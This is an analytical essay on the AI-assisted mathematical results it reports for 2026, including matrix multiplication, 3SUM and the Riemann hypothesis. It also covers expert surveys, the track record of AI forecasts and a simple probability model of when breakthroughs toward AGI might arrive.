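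In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. People had already done much of the groundwork. In 2013, according to Quanta Magazine, the mathematicians Hou and Luo used computer simulations to find a flow in a cylinder that might make a simpler set of equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the Millennium problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the allegation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself.

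### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. An unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes part of the prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

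*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. That matters because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once.

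OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts. About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, put the share of papers with such proofs at about 45 percent.

The 372 problems are about 9 percent of those the model tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the 9 percent isn't quite a success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants the company to publish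 the failures too. The failures would show where the model's abilities end, which forecasters most need to know. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself.

### Multiplying matrices

A square matrix is a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on, and his method saves one multiplication in eight at every level. For n = 1,024 there are ten levels, so the count falls from 8^10 to 7^10.

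| Method | Exponent | n^exponent for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1.07 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 282 million |
| Best method before October 2026 | 2.371 | 14 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 5.9 million |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 1.05 million |

(The figures for the two most recent methods leave out constant factors, which are so large that neither method is any use on a real computer.)

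For more than 30 years, researchers had lowered the exponent by refining an identity that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. OpenAI's model instead started from polynomial multiplication. A program can multiply two polynomials with n coefficients each by evaluating both at 2n − 1 points, multiplying the values at each point, and recovering the product from the results. This takes 2n − 1 multiplications, rather than the n² needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. The proof uses this saving by packing matrix products into polynomial products.

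People then improved the proof. The original proof showed that a method must exist but did not construct one, and it covered only matrices of complex numbers. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit construction using more elementary tools. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

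On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that 2.25 is also the minimum exponent. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that any method needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The proof relies on a seemingly unrelated problem, checking whether a list contains a duplicate. Any faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to shrink the circuits that check many separate lists below a proven minimum size. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any minimum above 2 than by the figure of 2.25.

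A conceptual breakthrough must reach something that refining the old approach could not, and the faster method is the clearest case of this in the 2026 results. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the Coppersmith-Winograd approach could never bring the exponent below 2.3078, so further refinement within that class could not have reached 2.25.

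### Two refuted assumptions and a quantum conjecture

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A program can sort the list and then, for each number, search inwards from both ends for two others that bring the total to zero, which takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Another problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n towns, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of failing to lower either exponent, computer scientists had come to assume that it couldn't be done. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were also hard, by showing that a faster method for any of them would speed up 3SUM or the search for routes.

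*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions in October. It simplifies and strengthens a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. The exponents are now 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method had no overheads. But the assumption was that the exponent couldn't fall at all. It rested on people's failure to find a better method, as do many claims about what machines can't do.

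The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much less of its input a quantum computer can read than an ordinary computer. If a quantum program reads its input T times before answering yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary program could read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat. For most inputs, it would soon have a good estimate of the quantum program's probability of answering yes. If the conjecture is true, exponential savings in reading are therefore possible only for inputs with special structure.

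The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November, using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

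A formula estimates how many prime numbers are below a number x. Its maximum error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on the line where the first coordinate is 1/2. If he was right, the error grows no faster than roughly the square root of x.

In August an Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from about 42 to 67 percent. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a first coordinate above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring slower-growing factors, OpenAI's result guarantees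 an estimate within 10^21, or about 5 percent, while the Riemann hypothesis would guarantee one within 10^12.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20, after about six weeks of work with Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces much of Alpöge's note on who did what. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result from OpenAI's October release. He says he had the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting to try them on the real problem. From then on, Claude increasingly left him behind.

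The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to settle a simpler, related hypothesis. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution he wanted to count. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so there can't be many solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of about √x theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one kind of symmetric function into another. Alpöge writes that this one line should astonish other mathematicians.

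The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), specialists confirmed within a day that the code proves Riemann's original statement and relies on no extra assumptions. Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole argument yet. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

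### New concepts or new combinations?

Scientific American found that the key step in one of the August results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the step creative but elementary. The magazine credited the model's superhuman patience in fitting pieces together, but the task was harder than that suggests. A field with 100,000 papers has about 5 billion pairs of papers, too many to work through, however patiently, without a good sense of which pairs are worth trying.

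Another explanation, Sutherland told Scientific American, is that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so some "hard" problems turn out to have easy solutions. This would explain many of the 372 results, but hardly the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had worked on.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the broadest assessment, covering 38 of the 372 groups of results. For each group, an AI model picked out the main devices in the proof, searched the literature for precedents, and graded how new the devices were. Xie gives no totals because many of the grades are mixed, but by a rough tally, the central device seems to be new in 16 groups, combines known ingredients in 9, falls between the two in 12, and is a minor refinement in one. These grades are provisional because an AI reader can easily miss an old precedent and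 the sample favours famous problems.

One manuscript extends the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem from whole numbers to fractions. That version had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions using equations. The model's proof avoids that step, and Xie grades its approach as new. A proof about Thompson's group F, an infinite group that is famously hard to analyse, instead relies on a 1983 theorem about functions. Nobody seems to have applied that theorem to such a question before. Applying established methods in new settings is one of the recurring patterns Xie found.

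Some of the apparent novelty comes from missing citations. A manuscript on the behaviour of hot plasmas uses an idea close to one in earlier work by two mathematicians. The summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript never mentions it. Xie also finds that part of the argument about matrix multiplication follows a template that Alman and a co-author published earlier in 2026. However, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), human researchers' account of the proof, says the proof uses new ideas.

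None of the 38 groups contains a new foundational theory, meaning a framework that reorganises a whole subject and lets mathematicians ask new questions. But few mathematicians ever produce one, and the model spent hours rather than decades on each problem. At least one of the new devices is already useful elsewhere. Xie reports that a lemma from a manuscript on one type of logic circuit also gives a result about many other types.

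It is still unclear how much the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford saw mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's weaker result but, at first glance, "completely different ingredients" in the full proof. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is theory-building and how much is existing technique. Either outcome would meet Tao's condition, so even a clear answer may not settle much about machines.

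So AI can already produce new methods that succeed where older ones failed, at least in fields where people have stated the questions precisely. It has not yet shown that it can create the concepts needed to state such questions.

### What the results say about scaling

The results are good evidence for scaling and gradual improvement in one respect. Many people thought that language models couldn't solve problems like these without some fundamental change, and general-purpose models solved them without any company announcing such a change. The solutions also didn't take enormous amounts of inference compute, except perhaps for the Riemann results.

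But companies have good reason to keep a new principle secret. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October release or explained how it trained the model, and it published the prompts for only ten results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can repeat the results with the model. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that, in a study published in *PNAS*, GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the solution to the Erdős problem by itself in eight attempts. A secret method found only in unreleased models therefore can't explain that result.

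The mathematical results of 2026 can't be used to separate the effects of scale from those of better methods, and neither can the fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in the same year. Even full disclosure might not be enough to separate them.

Mathematics also suits today's models unusually well because its answers can be checked. This helps in training, as it does for code, and lets people pick out the successes afterwards. A model that solves only 9 percent of the problems it tries can still produce hundreds of theorems if a program can recognise its correct proofs. In a subject without a checker, the same model would give one good answer for every ten bad ones, and someone would have to work out which were good.

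This advantage has limits. For the ten August results, the model found the arguments first and wrote the Lean proofs afterwards, so it didn't need Lean to correct each step. It could use what it had learned from checkable problems to find correct arguments without a checker. It is unclear whether that ability extends beyond mathematics and code. Understanding AI describes a scenario in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

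### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and published the results in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard they expect of each other. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

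In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Similarly, Lim and colleagues had found that agents training small models hardly ever changed their strategy.

Selection probably explains part of how models could be this unimaginative in the same month that one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A model that always sticks with its first idea will still solve some of 4,000 problems, because on some of them the first idea is good. A research group, however, needs decent work on the particular question it is studying, and no program can check whether a report has picked the right finding. The models also differ, since the strongest mathematical results came from internal ones. People helped too, as when Alpöge chose the direction for the Riemann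 proof, a task that Epoch AI found the models did badly.

Epoch AI's test covers only one organisation's work, and an average of 82 percent is close to its standard. A year of progress could close the gap. Still, the test gives better evidence than the proofs do of how well today's models handle research where judgement matters and nothing checks the answer.

### Could a machine have found general relativity?

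Hassabis has proposed a stricter test of whether a machine can produce new concepts. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. That theory, which Einstein completed in 1915, replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, describes the proposal.

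The test has three advantages. The system couldn't have read the answer, and we know a person could reach it from the same starting point. The system would also have to find the right question, since nobody in 1911 had posed the problem as a theorem to prove.

Judging the result would be hard, because general relativity was partly a new combination too. By 1911 Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and that gravity bends light. Riemann had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and other mathematicians had since worked out the methods of calculation that Einstein needed. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, so the system could even check its equations against that drift. If it succeeded, sceptics could say that it had only put the pieces together, as they do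 about the proofs of 2026, but the same objection would apply to Einstein.

A failure would also be ambiguous. People had written far less by 1911 than current models learn from, so the system might be too poorly trained to do any physics. Sutskever could reply that Einstein did physics after reading even less.

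## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Experts know more of the evidence than most people, so their opinions might help where the evidence is ambiguous. But a survey's result depends heavily on who answered and on the exact question, and experts have often been wrong about AI.

### The 2025 survey on scaling

The most quoted figure in the dispute comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In early 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 participants, two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

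Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76 percent figure to all 475 respondents, but it probably describes only those who chose the questions on AGI, who may hold stronger views than the rest.

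Live Science also narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models, and Fortune (2025) cited the result as support for LeCun's view of such models. AAAI's own summary refers more broadly to current machine learning paradigms. Anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches will work must also doubt that scaling language models will, so the press versions understate the respondents' scepticism.

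The phrase "scaling up" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects today's methods to reach AGI after ten years of incremental improvement could answer that scaling alone is unlikely to do it, and so could someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end. We therefore can't infer from the 76 percent figure how many respondents thought a conceptual breakthrough was necessary. AAAI's panel worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so respondents had seen at most the first reasoning models.

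The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events among the weaknesses the panel identified. Hassabis names much the same gaps.

AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 62 percent said at least half. The answers are hard to interpret because there is no obvious way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. If Olympiad mathematics counts as human-level reasoning, most of them were wrong within months, since general-purpose language models reached the gold-medal standard that summer, but if they meant dependable reasoning about everything people deal with, the question is still open. Many AAAI members work on logic, search and planning, so they may favour symbolic methods more than the field as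 a whole does.

An earlier survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, asked a similar question. Only 17 percent of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with any resources likely to exist this century, would solve practically every important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree. ChatGPT came out a few months later. No large survey seems to have repeated AAAI's question since the mathematical results of 2026, so nobody knows how many of the doubters have changed their minds.

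### Dates for different milestones

Surveys about dates are more common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between April 20 and May 11, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Anthropic polled its own staff in August 2026, while the polling company Morning Consult asked American adults the same questions. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. On November 25 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate for what he calls "Minimal AGI".

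| Who | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | Outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Legg | Doing the kinds of thinking that people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff | Being capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of them expect it by 2030 |
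| American adults | The same | 39% of them expect it by 2030 |

The optimistic views in this table are all compatible with the date of 2050. A system might think as well as a typical person by 2027 and make a great discovery in chemistry by 2029, but remain worse than a very good tax lawyer or film editor for another 20 years. Unlike Legg's milestone, the institute's definition also requires the system to be commercially available, to do at least 90 percent of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person.

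The answers also differ in kind, because Legg gives a probability and the 91 percent is a share of people. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery was 60 percent likely, all of them might say they expected it, even though none would be close to certain.

The institute's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The median expert also gives a 75 percent chance by 2065 on the same condition, so the date at which the overall chance reaches 50 percent is somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

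Strictly speaking, the institute asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that AGI exists. Answers to such a question can be scored, but the question is easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a misreading of an earlier question to the same panel. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", and then treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If everyone were sure that 40 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the right answer would be 40 percent, even though "rapid" would have no chance of winning a majority. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

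The clearest evidence that a question's wording affects forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it, which undercuts the paper's explanation that part of the gap arises because the second milestone requires economic deployment. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap looks more like an inconsistency in people's answers than two coherent forecasts.

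Anthropic's polls are more useful as evidence of why its staff and the public disagree. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expect it to do so by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if better knowledge of current models explained the difference, the groups should disagree about the present too. This is suggestive, though two groups can arrive at the same figure for different reasons. Anthropic's staff also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations. The public may be moving closer to the staff's view, since the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose to 44 percent in September.

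### How doubts about scaling affect the dates

Differences in wording can't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data still reach very different conclusions. They attribute much of this disagreement to beliefs about whether scaling is enough. In their scheme, people who think existing architectures need only incremental improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think deep learning is sound but needs some targeted innovations expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning needs replacing expect AGI in the 2050s or later.

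The reasoning is that if the method already exists, the date depends mostly on how fast companies can build data centers and improve what they have. If it doesn't, the forecaster has to add the time it will take to find one. The two big surveys fit this loosely, since most of AAAI's respondents doubted scaling and the institute's experts gave a late date. But the surveys had different respondents and different questions. The scheme is the researchers' judgement about idealised types, not a measured correlation. Measuring it would require asking the same people both questions.

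Some prominent people doubt that scaling will be enough but don't forecast a late date. LeCun rejects scaling, yet in October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he allowed that it could take much longer. Sutskever, who also thinks a new principle is needed, expects a machine that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years. Hassabis gives even odds that a big idea is missing and still expects AGI within three years. Doubts about scaling lead to a late forecast only if the forecaster also expects the missing idea to take a long time to find.

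### Predictions that came too early and too late

Forecasters have made errors in both directions, sometimes large ones.

| Prediction | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes world chess champion | 1957 | Within 10 years | Took 40 years |
| Machines can do any work a person can | 1965 | Within 20 years | Not yet |
| Best score on the MATH test by mid-2022 | 2021 | 13% | 50% |
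| AI reaches Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | August–September 2025 | 60% chance | Happened in September 2026 |

Herbert Simon made the first prediction with Allen Newell and the second alone. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was similarly hopeful, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Some sceptics of that period were more accurate. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won the bet.

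Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is limited. The pattern is still a reason to be suspicious of predictions about 20 years ahead, which are near enough to be interesting but too distant to be proved wrong soon. The institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 were 21 and 24 years away when the panel gave them.

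A forecast can fall in that range and still be right, though. Legg wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, which was then 17 years away, and he has hardly changed the date since. Other forecasts have moved much earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is fairly easy to meet. If forecasters had kept AGI the same number of years away, the date would have moved six years later instead.

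Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is the best-known recent mistake on the pessimistic side. If he meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong, since ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 four months later. He has defended a narrower reading, that scaling would not make models truthful or reliable. This holds up better, because models still produce confidently worded falsehoods. The essay gave no date or measure that would settle which reading is correct.

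Two months later he offered Elon Musk a bet that can be scored. He named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and he would lose if it managed three. They included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's model had already done the second for many of its October results, and Claude had done it for the Riemann hypothesis. AI may well be able to do that before the deadline, but success in the kitchen looks less likely.

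The Olympiad forecast comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, ten years too late. The experts did better, but they still considered the outcome very unlikely. They gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours them by only that factor, and a single result can't show that they are generally the better forecasters.

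The Millennium Prize forecast is harder to score. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median of 60 percent, with a quarter of the experts at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less. Only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, people from industry and think tank staff (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Most of the experts gave the event better than even odds, and it happened. But the Navier-Stokes result arrived only about a year after the survey. If the median expert thought the event equally likely in each of the 15 years, given that it had not happened yet, 60 percent overall implies only about 6 percent for the first year. Most experts probably expected the chance to start lower and rise, in which case they would have given the first year even less.

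The same panel may also have underestimated software progress. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI would take over most AI research during 2027. That deadline has not passed, but early progress was slower than forecast. The scenario had AI fixing 85 percent of the software bugs in a test called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models fixed about 75 percent. Its forecasters later judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace.

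Three of the project's researchers moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) recounts, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is reasonable, but this reversal within two years shows that the dates were never known very precisely.

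Most predictions of general intelligence whose deadlines have passed set the date too early, while many recent predictions about particular tests set it too late. Both patterns could continue, because a test with a clear score attracts effort and gives developers something to train on, while a broad milestone also includes work that nobody has learned to score. However, the famous predictions in this record are famous partly because they went wrong, so they may not be representative. Only the tournaments and panels fixed their questions in advance.

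### Right about the date, wrong about the cause

A forecaster can get a date right for the wrong reason. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He gave no date, but the 1997 match refuted his view of what chess requires, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Simon's date was 30 years too early, and he was also wrong about the method, because he expected programs to win by selecting moves as people do. If the necessary chips had existed in 1967, his date would have been right, but his theory of chess would still have been wrong.

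The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, is a modern example of the same difficulty. It jumped to 50 percent with Google's Minerva, a very large language model further trained on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its steps, answered each question many times and chose the most common answer. A forecaster who predicted 50 percent might have been counting on size, better data or chain of thought, and the score would have supported all three reasons equally.

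If AGI does arrive by 2028, as Legg predicted, it will also be impossible to tell whether scaling alone would have produced it by then. He formed his view in the early 2000s, largely from the growth of computing power and data, but the transformer and reinforcement learning on checkable answers came later and would have contributed to the result.

To test a belief about what causes progress, a forecaster has to predict what a particular method will achieve with a particular amount of computing power. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained in the same way with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted how often the model would solve a set of coding problems, but found that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

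## Why unforeseen breakthroughs make forecasts hard

Any forecast of AGI depends on three unknowns: whether known methods will be enough with more scale and gradual improvement, when researchers will find the missing idea if those methods fall short, and what that idea will make possible. A forecaster can be confident about one and ignorant of the others. Sutskever thinks a principle is missing, but his estimate of when a machine will learn like a person ranges from 5 to 20 years away. Even after a breakthrough, its uses can be hard to predict. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, and the researchers could hardly have guessed that such networks would be proving theorems nine years later.

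Researchers could in principle find out whether known methods are enough to overcome the limits of machine reasoning by developing them far enough, because those methods already exist. But the date and effects of a breakthrough depend on an idea nobody has had yet, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict such things.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper set out to refute theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) summarizes Popper's reasoning as follows. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and historians who look for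 one are misguided. McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper defends briefly by saying that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a more general version, that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. The same limit would therefore apply to an AI forecaster, since a machine that could describe the missing principle would already have found it. A physicist in 1911 could have said that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, because Mercury's orbit didn't fit it, but could not have said exactly what would replace it without working out Einstein's general relativity.

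Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people don't have yet, then nobody has it. A professor might tell students that they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that people will probably discover many things that nobody expects, but notes that this is a conjecture from experience, which logic alone can't establish. It adds that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set.

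The objection seems right, and it narrows Popper's conclusion to the claim that nobody can state a new idea in advance. People can still estimate how often new ideas arrive, just as an insurer can use past fires to estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper himself allowed that economists can predict some developments under specified conditions. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) likewise claims only that future knowledge will be inscrutable to us "in substantial measure".

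The insurer's method works only if next year resembles the past, and Popper separately warned that a trend, unlike a universal law, can stop when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which isn't true of society. The scaling law for pretraining loss is the kind of conditional prediction Popper accepted, since it gives the loss developers will get if they train a certain kind of model with a certain amount of compute. The frequency of breakthroughs is at best a trend. Forecasters can reasonably estimate it, but the old count could become misleading if there is a change in who does the research or how they do it.

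### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

Economists already model innovation this way. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, note that the standard theory of innovation-driven growth treats technical advances as random arrivals whose frequency depends on research spending. In the simplest model, the average rate is steady, at r breakthroughs a year, and each arrives independently of the others. The chances for a period of t years are:

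at least one breakthrough = 1 − e^(−rt)

at least two = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

If breakthroughs happen once every five years on average, there is a 37 percent chance of none in a given five-year period and a 26 percent chance of at least two.

The forecaster also needs a guess about how many breakthroughs AGI requires. Hassabis gives even odds that existing techniques and incremental innovation are enough, and otherwise expects one or two big ideas. Splitting the second half evenly gives a 50 percent chance that AGI requires no breakthrough, 25 percent that it requires one and 25 percent that it requires two. The chance that researchers will have every necessary idea within five years is then

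0.50 + 0.25 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.72

A sceptic might instead give a 10 percent chance that no breakthrough is needed, a 45 percent chance that one is, and a 45 percent chance that two are.

| Chance that no breakthrough is necessary | Average wait for a breakthrough | All necessary ideas within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 72% | 86% |
| 50% | 10 years | 62% | 72% |
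| 10% | 5 years | 50% | 76% |
| 10% | 10 years | 32% | 50% |

A five-year forecast depends more on whether the forecaster thinks known methods are enough than on how often breakthroughs come. Moving from Hassabis's view to the sceptic's lowers the forecast by 22 or 30 percentage points, while doubling the average wait for a breakthrough lowers it by 10 or 18.

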